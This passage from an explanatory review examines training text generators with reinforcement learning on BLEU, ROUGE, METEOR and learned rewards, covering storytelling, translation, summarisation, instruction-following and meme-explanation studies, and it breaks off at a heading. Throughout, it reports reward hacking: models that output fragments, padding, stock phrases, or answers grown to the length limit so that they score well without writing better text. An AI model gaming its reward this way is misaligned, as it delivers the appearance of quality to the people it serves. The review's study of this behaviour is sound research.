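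So CIDEr training may have made the stories worse while barely changing the automatic scores, but a second human test suggests otherwise. Workers compared stories from several models with those of AREL, the learned reward in the last row of the table. On relevance, they preferred the CIDEr model's story to AREL's in 28.2% of cases, and the imitation model's in 25.1%. The CIDEr model also did better on expressiveness (26.6% against 18.8%) and concreteness (24.6% against 20.3%). These comparisons are indirect, since nobody judged the two models side by side, but they make it uncertain whether CIDEr training did any harm.

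Neither test included the METEOR or ROUGE models. The evidence against them is the printed examples and the collapse of the other scores, which is probably enough for text like "They were to be a of the".

### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues' own proposal, Adversarial REward Learning (AREL), replaces the metric with a second network, a reward model that scores a sentence together with its photo. Training alternates between the two networks. The reward model learns to score human stories above the story network's, and the story network learns to write stories that the reward model scores highly. If the story network finds a phrase that scores too high, later reward training can lower that score, which METEOR's fixed formula doesn't allow.

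The story network's objective also contains a term that works against collapse. Up to a constant, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{W \sim \pi}[R(W)] + H(\pi),$$

where $R(W)$ is the learned reward of story $W$ and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many different stories. A network that wrote one string over and over would lose most of the second term.

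AREL barely changed the automatic scores, raising METEOR from 34.8 to 35.0, but human readers saw a much larger difference. Workers preferred AREL's stories to the imitation model's by 61.7% to 25.1% on relevance and by 66.1% to 18.8% on expressiveness, with the rest ties. In a Turing test, they took AREL's stories for human in 38.4% of judgements, against 22.4% for the imitation model's. A standard generative adversarial network, which also trains a second network to tell human from machine text, reached 34.3%, so much of the gain seems to come from learning the reward from human stories rather than from the details of AREL.

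The stories were still not very good. In *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, Modi and Parde (2019) retrained AREL and examined its 1,010 test stories. They found repeated sentences in 19.7% of them and sentences that read like isolated captions ("this is a picture of...") in 29.0%. They suspect that the repetition occurs because the network writes all five sentences in parallel without keeping track of what the others contain. If so, changing the reward may do little to reduce it. In one of their examples of a bad story with a high score, two consecutive sentences describe the flowers as "so beautiful". That story's METEOR score was 34, close to the average for the whole test set.

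### Three rewards for three qualities

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, went back to hand-written rewards but used several at once. Their method, ReCo-RL, has a composite reward, a weighted sum of separate rewards, with equal weights on its three parts:

- **Relevance** measures how many of a sentence's words and word pairs occur in the references, with extra weight for those that name things the references mention.
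- **Coherence** is the probability, according to a fine-tuned language model, that a sentence really follows the one before it.
- **Expressiveness** is 1 minus the BLEU score of a sentence against the model's own earlier sentences, so repeated phrases lower it.

The first part of the reward is still an overlap metric, close to BLEU. Used alone, it might lead the network to the same tricks, but nonsense should score badly on coherence, and repeating a phrase that happens to score well lowers the expressiveness score. Hu and colleagues also kept the imitation loss in every update, weighted equally with the reinforcement learning loss, so the network kept learning from human stories.

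People compared 500 of ReCo-RL's stories with those of four other models, with three people judging each pair. One of these, HSRL, is an earlier reinforcement learning method designed to keep a story on one topic. Each cell below gives the percentage who preferred ReCo-RL, then the percentage who preferred the other model.

| Other model | Its METEOR score | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
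|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSRL | 30.1 | 53.8 – 36.1 | 51.9 – 38.0 | 53.3 – 38.6 |
| Imitation only | 34.8 | 64.1 – 27.0 | 57.7 – 34.3 | 61.0 – 30.5 |
| AREL | 35.2 | 62.2 – 27.6 | 58.7 – 31.3 | 58.6 – 32.4 |
| BLEU reward | 35.2 | 74.5 – 17.6 | 72.3 – 18.9 | 71.5 – 19.5 |

In Hu and colleagues' human comparisons, ReCo-RL beat four models, three of which had higher METEOR scores than its 33.9. HSRL had the lowest METEOR score of all and came closest to ReCo-RL. The model trained on BLEU tied for the highest METEOR score but lost by the widest margin, and its stories fell back on phrases like "we had a lot of people there". That model never produced gibberish and had better METEOR and BLEU-4 scores than the model trained by imitation alone, but it probably wrote worse stories.

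The human comparison gives ReCo-RL an advantage in one respect, because the workers' instructions defined expressiveness partly as the absence of repetition, which the third reward encourages. The other two criteria also share their names with rewards. Hu and colleagues did not test versions with one reward removed, so most of the gain could come from a single reward.

### Differences from current explanation models

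The METEOR run shows that the metric can reward gibberish, but the model used was especially likely to produce it. Its decoder was a single recurrent layer with 512 hidden units, and it had learned English only from VIST stories. A current language model is pretrained on far more text and rarely writes "a of the". Because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model samples, such a model would probably take longer to produce the same strings, and it might first raise its METEOR score in readable ways, such as by using stock phrases and padding.

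Wang and colleagues also don't describe a KL penalty to keep the metric runs near the imitation model. The KL terms in their paper belong to AREL. Kmainasi and colleagues include such a penalty in their work on memes, and the imitation loss in ReCo-RL has a similar effect. That loss may not be what kept Hu and colleagues' BLEU model readable, because the scores in Wang and colleagues' BLEU run didn't collapse either, and they report no imitation loss during that run. Comparing METEOR runs with and without a penalty would be a better test, but neither paper reports that comparison.

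METEOR was the only reward for stories, because a story has no correct class for the network to predict.

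## BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, from 2016 to 2025

Translations and summaries have no class label either, so researchers who trained models on BLEU or ROUGE also rewarded the text alone. In 2016, Google raised its translation system's BLEU score this way, but human evaluation showed no matching improvement. In 2017, training on ROUGE alone made summaries much harder to read, but they stayed readable when the model was also trained to imitate human summaries. Two experiments from 2025 trained modern language models with GRPO, with conflicting results. One found BLEU about as good a reward as a learned model of human preferences, and the other found that ROUGE mostly made answers worse.

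### Google's translation system

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe a recurrent translation network with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers. They first trained it to imitate human translations, then used reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score directly.

Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, Wu and colleagues wrote a substitute called GLEU. It counts every run of one to four words in the output and in the reference. GLEU is the smaller of precision and recall for these runs. If $M$ runs match, and the output has $H$ runs and the reference $R$, then

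$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{M}{H}, \frac{M}{R}\right) = \frac{M}{\max(H, R)}.$$

This formula discourages padding much more than METEOR's does. Adding a word to the end of an output creates four new runs that end with it, of one, two, three and four words. A stock word that matches only on its own therefore adds one to $M$ and four to $H$. Once the output is as long as the reference, this raises GLEU only if the score was below 0.25. With METEOR, adding a word can raise the expected score even if the word has only a small chance of matching.

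GLEU can still score scrambled text above a sound paraphrase. A 20-word reference has 74 runs, and a copy scrambled so that no two neighbouring words stay together matches only the 20 single words, so it scores 20/74, or 0.27. The paraphrase from the METEOR examples scores about 0.14.

For each source sentence, Wu and colleagues sampled 15 translations and used their average score as the baseline, much as GRPO does. They also kept imitation in the training objective, which was typically

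$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{mixed}} = 0.017 \times \mathcal{O}_{\text{imitation}} + \mathcal{O}_{\text{GLEU}},$$

and they stopped when BLEU on a separate set of sentences no longer improved.

On English-to-French development sentences, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 when the system chose translations by probability alone. Wu and colleagues then adjusted the search to favour translations that had a suitable length and covered the whole source sentence. With these adjustments, the system trained only by imitation scored 31.4 and the reinforced system 32.2, so the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. Wu and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning having already trained the network not to leave out parts of the source.

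The BLEU improvement did not show up in their human evaluation, perhaps because it was too small for readers to notice. The scores show no sign of a collapse like that of the METEOR stories. GLEU's treatment of padding, the imitation term or the early stop may have prevented one, or the task itself may have, since good translations of a sentence vary less than stories about the same photos.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

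Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tested the effect of the imitation term directly. They trained a recurrent network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using about 287,000 articles with summaries averaging 53 tokens. After a first stage of imitation, they continued training in two ways. One version used only ROUGE-L as its reward, and the other minimised a mixture of the reinforcement learning loss and the imitation loss:

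$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{ROUGE}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{imitation}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

The weight on imitation looks tiny, but the two losses are on different scales, so it does not show how much imitation influenced training.

The reinforcement learning method was the one Rennie and colleagues had used for captions. The network generates two summaries, one by sampling and one by always choosing the most probable next word. Training makes the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score is higher than the other summary's, and less likely if it is lower.

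Paulus and colleagues then showed people 100 test articles with the competing summaries, without saying which model wrote which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. In the table, ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares word pairs.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
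|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE-L reward and imitation | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered both human ratings. Even the relevance rating fell, although ROUGE is supposed to measure coverage of the important content.

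The summaries usually began well but broke into fragments towards the end. One, about a Formula One race, includes the words "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. ROUGE-L probably encourages such fragments because it allows gaps between matched words, so a stray "in" or "the" can extend a match without being part of a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped mid-sentence.

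Adding the imitation loss fixed the readability problem but removed about 60% of the gain in ROUGE-L. The story experiments lacked this kind of comparison, which uses the same network and metric with and without something to keep the text close to human writing. It is less clear that the mixed model was better than imitation alone, since its ratings were only about 0.3 points higher on a ten-point scale and Paulus and colleagues report no margin of error. The mixed model also made mistakes that would barely affect a ROUGE score. Its summary of the Formula One article says Jenson Button was someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the article was referring to two other drivers and to 11 races since a collision in Belgium.

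### From metrics to learned rewards

Researchers began using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE as rewards because of a mismatch between how text generators were trained and how they were used. During imitation training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but when it is used, it has to continue from its own, so its errors accumulate. Rewarding the model for the metric score of its finished text avoids this mismatch.

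When training on overlap metrics produced text that scored well but wasn't fluent, some researchers, including Paulus and colleagues, added an imitation loss. Others wrote additional rewards by hand, like the three in Hu and colleagues' work on stories. Later, metrics that compare meaning replaced those that count words, which greatly reduced reward hacking, according to Gehrmann. BLEURT, for example, appeared in 2020, was tested in a public comparison of translation metrics that year, and was used as a reward in 2021.

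Meanwhile, a separate group of researchers was learning rewards from human choices, first in games and robotics. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied this approach to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People compared summaries, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the summariser to score highly on the reward model. This work made PPO popular for text. Stiennon and colleagues also checked how well ROUGE correlated with the human preferences, but Gehrmann points out that they did not test the newer metrics that compare meaning. They therefore did not establish whether a reward model was better than the best metric available at the time.

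The two groups still rarely cite each other. Gehrmann counted citations in papers published since 2021 and found that fewer than 10% crossed from one field to the other. He argues that this leads researchers to overlook useful tools. In one of his tests, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters chose correctly between two similar English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

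Learned reward models are expensive to build and slow to run, which is one reason some researchers have returned to simple metrics. GRPO had worked well on mathematics with rewards that checked only the final answer. In 2025, two groups asked whether an equally simple score could work for open-ended text.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU agreed with people. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models, and left out ties. The site has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. They then counted how often the user's preferred answer had the higher BLEU score.

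| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
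| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The introduction to *BLEUBERI* gives 75.6% for the largest reward model. BLEU with five references came close to the reward models, but always choosing the longer answer scores 65.1%, so BLEU beat a rule that ignores content by about nine points.

BLEU's formula explains why reference length matters here:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

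$p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that occur in a reference, $w_n$ is the weight for that length, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the closest reference. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the scores of short outputs. Neither BP nor the precision part alone agreed well with users. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, BLEU agreed less with users as this difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78).

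BLEU counts a phrase found in any of the references, while METEOR uses only the best-matching reference. Chang and colleagues also smoothed BLEU's counts, which avoids the zero scores that made rewards sparse when Wang and colleagues trained on stories with BLEU as the reward.

A metric that agrees closely with human preferences on Chatbot Arena is not guaranteed to be a good reward for GRPO. The answers in each Chatbot Arena pair came from different models, so they probably differed more than the samples GRPO compares, which come from a single model.

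#### Training data and results

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. Most of the prompts involved writing, one of the areas where BLEU had performed best relative to the reward models. People had written 45.2% of the reference answers, and language models such as ChatGPT the rest. The researchers then ran each starting model on these prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

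They trained three models for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight answers per prompt. Two were pretrained Qwen2.5 models without the usual instruction training. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, first needed SFT on the full 50,000 prompts to learn how to respond to a request. The table gives averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, where GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
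|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly ahead on Llama. The random reward did little for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the improvement did not come from GRPO alone. But when SFT ran for as many steps as GRPO, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The experiment therefore supports BLEU as a cheap replacement for a reward model more than it supports BLEU over simply imitating the same references. (Chang and colleagues note that no comparison of SFT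 and GRPO is entirely fair, because the two use training steps so differently.)

The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, 38.8 with medium ones and 33.4 with the easiest, compared with 34.3 for the starting model. When a model's answers already overlap heavily with the references, raising BLEU further seems to bring no benefit and may do slight harm.

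#### Human ratings and facts

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any model outputs before, compared answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. The second rater therefore preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of cases, and preferred the BLEU version more often than that only if fewer than 5% of the comparisons were ties. The ratings are consistent with the claim that the two versions were about equal, but they are also consistent with a moderate disadvantage for BLEU.

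Chang and colleagues also extracted factual claims from the answers and checked them against web searches. The BLEU version scored 89.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 on another, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the reward-model version. On a third set they scored about the same, at 60.5 and 60.7. So training with BLEU did not make the model copy the references' style at the expense of facts.

When trained with BLEU as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. BLEU probably didn't cause this, because the version trained with a reward model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining.

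### ROUGE, BERTScore and PrefBERT on long answers

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, reached a much less favourable result for overlap metrics, even though the lead author of *BLEUBERI* worked on this paper too. They compared four GRPO rewards on answers of roughly 185 words:

- **ROUGE-L**, as in the summary experiment.
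- **BERTScore**, computed against the same reference as ROUGE-L.
- **GRM-llama-3B**, a general reward model with three billion parameters that scores an answer without a reference.
- **PrefBERT**, their own model, with only 150 million parameters.

PrefBERT takes the reference and the generated answer as input and predicts a rating. Li and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 and converted each rating $s$ to a reward between 0 and 1 with $(s-1)/4$. Like ROUGE, it needs a reference, but it learns from the ratings which differences from the reference matter.

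The training prompts came from three sources. ELI5 has questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Alpaca has instructions answered by an older OpenAI model. LongForm has human-written texts, mostly from the web, paired with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. There were about 29,500 training prompts and 3,300 test prompts. The starting models were the 1.5-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which were already trained to follow instructions.

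GPT-4 rated the test answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, conciseness and completeness. Four of the authors rated answers to 150 of the prompts on the same scale, without seeing the model names. The table shows how often each model's answers scored at least 4, and the average answer length of the 3B models.

| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B models | GPT-4, 3B models | Authors, 3B models | Words per answer |
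|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| SFT on the references | 14.6% | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

GPT-4 gave high scores to models trained with either learned reward, PrefBERT or the general reward model. By its scores, training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made the models worse, and the smaller model much worse. Human raters agreed about PrefBERT but not about the general reward model, which had led to answers averaging 710 words. During training with that reward, answers reached the length limit by step 60, a clear case of a model hacking a learned reward.

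The human figure for PrefBERT is given as an average of 51%, but its scores on the three datasets are given as 60%, 55% and 55%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The true average is probably higher than 51%, which would strengthen the case for PrefBERT.

The ROUGE-L model wrote coherent text, but Li and colleagues describe its answers as generic and sometimes repetitive, and the share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. When asked to categorise three AI technologies, it defined each one without categorising them. A modern model trained on an overlap metric may well fail in the same way, by writing fluent text that does not do what the user asked.

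### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| | BLEU experiment | PrefBERT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | two pretrained models, one after basic SFT | instruction-trained models |
| References | Tulu 3 answers, or answers from strong models | Reddit, web documents and an older model's answers |
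| References per prompt | one, or five in a side test | one |
| Training prompts | 5,000 hardest of 50,000 | 29,500, not selected for difficulty |
| Answers sampled per prompt | 8 | 4 |
| Length limit in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Judges | GPT-4.1-mini and two authors | GPT-4 and four authors |

The metrics differ too, but this probably isn't the main reason, because results improved with BERTScore in one experiment and declined with it in the other. Using five references, Chang and colleagues got the same average, 44.2, with BERTScore as with BLEU. Li and colleagues used BERTScore with one reference, and GPT-4 rated the result below the starting model.

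The starting models may explain why the results differ. A pretrained model that barely follows instructions can improve a lot by becoming more like almost any sensible answer. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, training with BLEU closed about 60% of the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's starting score and that of the developer's instruction-trained version, and about 40% of the gap for Qwen2.5-3B. Li and colleagues began with instruction-trained models, which had less left to learn from a reference. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Chang and colleagues deliberately left out instruction-trained models and Li and colleagues did not try pretrained ones. Model size may also matter, since training with either overlap metric hurt the 1.5B model far more than the 3B one.

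**References.** The effect of references is better tested, because Chang and colleagues varied them while keeping the prompts and the starting model fixed. With the 1,000 hardest prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 with the Tulu 3 references, between 41.2 and 42.9 with those from four other models, and only 34.6 with those from Gemini, almost the same as the untrained model's score. The reason may be length, since Gemini is a strong model and unlikely to have written poor references. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so even the longest possible answer would have had a brevity penalty of around 0.73. The reward may mostly have taught the model to write more.

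Adding references did not help much. The run with five references, including Gemini's, averaged 44.2, slightly below the run with only the Tulu 3 reference. Gemini's long answers did no visible harm in this mixture, perhaps because BLEU's brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output.

Li and colleagues did not vary their references, but their SFT results suggest that the references were worse than what the models could already write. SFT cut the 3B model's share of good answers from 53.2% to 14.1% by GPT-4's ratings and from 37.8% to 13.4% by Li and colleagues' own. They blame the casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit answers used as references. In the BLEU experiment, by contrast, SFT on the references improved every model. If imitating a reference makes a model worse, rewarding the model for resembling that reference is unlikely to improve it. Running SFT on reference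 explanations and having people rate the results would be a simple way to check the references before rewarding overlap with them.

PrefBERT complicates this account because it used the same references and still produced the best-rated 3B model. It may have learned to give high scores to good answers that differ from the reference, or it may largely ignore the reference. Testing PrefBERT without the reference would show which is true, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

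**Choice of prompts.** Chang and colleagues saw no improvement with easy prompts, and Li and colleagues did not filter theirs by difficulty. The lack of filtering might explain a lack of progress but not the decline, because random prompts still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 40.7 in the BLEU experiment.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, training with the general reward model failed because answers grew far too long. Length can't explain the ROUGE-L result, because the model trained with ROUGE-L gave slightly shorter answers than the starting model. Length does help to explain why the two papers give such different impressions of reward models. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward model, its answers averaged 554 tokens, compared with 686 for the version trained with BLEU. Their 512-token maximum during training, which was lower than Li and colleagues', may have prevented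 similar growth, or their reward model may have been less biased towards length. Neither paper tested the effect of changing only the maximum.

**Strength of optimisation.** Li and colleagues trained their models on about 118,000 sampled answers and Chang and colleagues on about 40,000, with the same learning rate. Li and colleagues think the ROUGE signal was too weak, because the reward rose by only 0.05 during training. But that is not a small rise in ROUGE-L compared with earlier work. Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-L score rose by 0.036 on the same scale while readability collapsed, and the rise in the ROUGE run on stories was about 0.04. GRPO would also have scaled up small differences in reward. The signal might therefore have been strong enough to change the model but too noisy to improve it. This is a conjecture, because neither paper varied the KL penalty or had anyone rate answers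 from different points in training.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one looks only at human ratings. The authors who rated the 3B models gave a score of at least 4 to 41.7% of the ROUGE-L answers and 37.8% of the starting model's, whereas GPT-4 ranked the starting model higher. With 150 prompts, a difference of four percentage points could be chance, so these ratings show neither harm nor clear benefit. The same raters also ranked ROUGE-L above the general reward model, which is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that people rated BLEU and a reward model about equally. However, Chang and colleagues did not ask people to compare the BLEU version with its starting model, so the evidence that BLEU improved anything comes from GPT-4.1-mini and the factual checks.

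The human ratings also have weaknesses. All six raters were co-authors of the papers, and style may have influenced them. As an example of better instruction following, Li and colleagues print PrefBERT's answer to a request for three sentences about Jagadeesh Kanna. The answer describes him as a technology entrepreneur, while the reference says he is a film actor. They praise the answer's depth and context but do not mention the contradiction. No one rated the 1.5B models by hand, so only GPT-4 judged the steepest declines in either paper, from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore.

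## Hateful and propagandistic memes: METEOR beside a label reward

The meme models trained by Kmainasi and colleagues produce a label as well as an explanation, so METEOR is only one part of their reward, most of which is for giving the correct label in the right format. Their output did not collapse as the METEOR stories did. The labels improved, METEOR rose by a few hundredths on Hateful Memes, and the explanations printed in the paper are readable. It is much less certain that the METEOR reward improved the explanations, because the study had no comparable run without it and no human rating of the results.

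### The memes and their references

The English data come from Facebook Hateful Memes, a 2020 benchmark. Its designers changed the picture or the caption of some hateful memes to make harmless ones, so a model has to consider both together. Of the 8,500 training memes, 3,019 are hateful, as are 750 of the 2,000 test memes.

ArMeme, the second dataset, contains Arabic memes from social media in four classes: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other. It has 4,007 training memes, and its classes are very unbalanced. A model that labeled every test meme "not propaganda" would have 65.8% accuracy, so macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy here.

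Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025) generated the reference explanations for both datasets in *MemeIntel* by giving GPT-4o each meme with its gold label and asking for an explanation of fewer than 100 words. The training references average 87 words for Hateful Memes and 94 for ArMeme. For ArMeme, the meme models learn from English explanations of Arabic memes.

Three people then rated each explanation in a sample on a scale from 1 to 5. For Hateful Memes, the sample was the whole test set, and average ratings ranged from 4.01 for faithfulness to 4.18 for clarity. For the English ArMeme explanations, the sample was 200 test examples, and averages ranged from 3.81 for plausibility to 4.50 for clarity. The raters did not score the training references, which METEOR uses during reinforcement learning. METEOR therefore rewards similarity to GPT-4o's text, most of which nobody had checked. Because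 GPT-4o was given the gold label, it would probably have written a justification even when the label was wrong.

### Five rewards

The starting model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model with eight billion parameters that accepts images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kmainasi and colleagues prepared three SFT versions of it:

- The first learned from labels and explanations.
- The second also learned from detailed labels, such as the group a hateful meme attacks or the propaganda technique it uses.
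- The third also learned from reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 had written with the gold labels in view.

They then applied GRPO, with 16 outputs per meme and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The composite reward had five parts:

| Reward | Weight | Condition for the full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.35 | reasoning, label and explanation all in the expected structure |
| Label | 0.35 | correct class |
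| METEOR | 0.12 | explanation identical, or nearly so, to the reference |
| Thinking length | 0.10 | reasoning of at least a minimum length |
| Explanation length | 0.08 | explanation of 100 words |

Kmainasi and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best macro-F1 on development data. Macro-F1 does not measure the quality of the explanations, so a different METEOR weight might have improved them.

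Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) say they chose METEOR because it can be computed efficiently during training. Their paper, *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?*, describes MemeReason, an earlier version of the system. MemeReason had no thinking-length reward, and its weights were 0.5 for format, 0.4 for the label and 0.05 each for METEOR and explanation length.

With the newer weights, a correct label adds 0.35 to the reward, while an increase of 0.1 in METEOR adds only 0.012, although GRPO can magnify this when all the outputs in a group have the same label. The explanation-length reward also limits padding. For an explanation of $L$ words it is

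$$R_{\text{exp}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(L-100)^2}{2 \times 20^2}\right).$$

Going from 100 words to 120 lowers this term from 1 to 0.61, which reduces the total reward by 0.031 after weighting. METEOR would have to rise by 0.26 to offset that, so padding beyond 100 words would almost never increase the total. Below 100 words this conflict doesn't arise, and a longer text can raise both rewards.

### Similarity and accuracy before training

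Before training anything, Kmainasi and colleagues tested nine existing models on Hateful Memes, each with and without a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 with step-by-step prompting had the highest macro-F1, 0.719, and the lowest METEOR score, 0.072. Llama-4-Scout without that prompt had a METEOR score of 0.252 but a macro-F1 of 0.580. Across the 18 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between macro-F1 and METEOR is about −0.35. With so few points, this is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but the combinations that produced better labels did not tend to produce explanations closer to the references.

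On average, step-by-step prompting raised macro-F1 by 0.022 but lowered METEOR from 0.219 to 0.157. Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that the prompting leads models away from the concise style of the references, which would mean that METEOR was partly measuring style.

Length could also produce very low scores. If a 15-word explanation matches ten words of an 87-word reference, its METEOR score is at most 0.125 under the 2005 formula, however good the explanation is. Some outputs may also have lacked a readable explanation. Since no one rated these explanations, the score of 0.072 doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 explained the memes badly or just differently from GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 also wrote the reasoning traces for SFT, and people rated a sample of those for Hateful Memes above 4.6 out of 5 on all four criteria. The traces were a different kind of text, written with the gold label available, but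 their ratings make it less likely that GPT-4.1 could not explain hateful memes.

### Results by stage

The table gives results on the test memes. Its first row shows the starting model with step-by-step prompting. "Detailed SFT" adds the detailed labels, and "reasoning SFT" adds these labels and the reasoning traces.

| Training | Hateful Memes: macro-F1 | METEOR | BERTScore | ArMeme: macro-F1 | METEOR | BERTScore |
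|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.694 | 0.202 | 0.581 | 0.281 | 0.173 | 0.598 |
| Basic SFT | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Detailed SFT | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning SFT | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| GRPO without SFT | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.332 | 0.421 | 0.711 |
| Basic SFT, then GRPO | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.579 | 0.443 | 0.742 |
| Detailed SFT, then GRPO | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.557 | 0.439 | 0.741 |
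| Reasoning SFT, then GRPO | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.577 | 0.441 | 0.741 |
| The same with the thinking-length reward | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.597 | 0.441 | 0.740 |

Kmainasi and colleagues may have swapped two ArMeme rows. They write that GRPO after detailed SFT reached a macro-F1 of 0.58, but their table lists that result for the run that began with basic SFT.

On Hateful Memes, the best system improved on reasoning SFT by 0.02 in both macro-F1 and METEOR, while BERTScore stayed at 0.78. In the run that started from basic SFT, METEOR rose from 0.48 to 0.50 and BERTScore fell from 0.77 to 0.76. This would fit a model learning to match the references' words without getting closer to their meaning, but the differences are tiny. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the true rise in METEOR could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, and the true fall in BERTScore anywhere from almost zero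 to 0.02.

Every result also comes from a single random seed. Kmainasi and colleagues tested the macro-F1 gains by repeatedly resampling the test memes. On Hateful Memes, plain GRPO's gain over reasoning SFT was not significant (p = 0.12), but the other gains over SFT were. Resampling measures how much the results depend on which memes are in the test set, but not how much they would change if training were repeated. They report no such test for METEOR or BERTScore.

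ArMeme does not show the same divergence, since METEOR and BERTScore improved about equally. From reasoning SFT to the best supervised system, METEOR rose from 0.43 to 0.441 and BERTScore from 0.73 to 0.740. The GRPO runs that followed SFT finished with METEOR scores between 0.439 and 0.443, even though one had started at 0.35. They may have reached a limit on how well a model can predict the wording of a reference it can't see.

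#### GRPO without SFT

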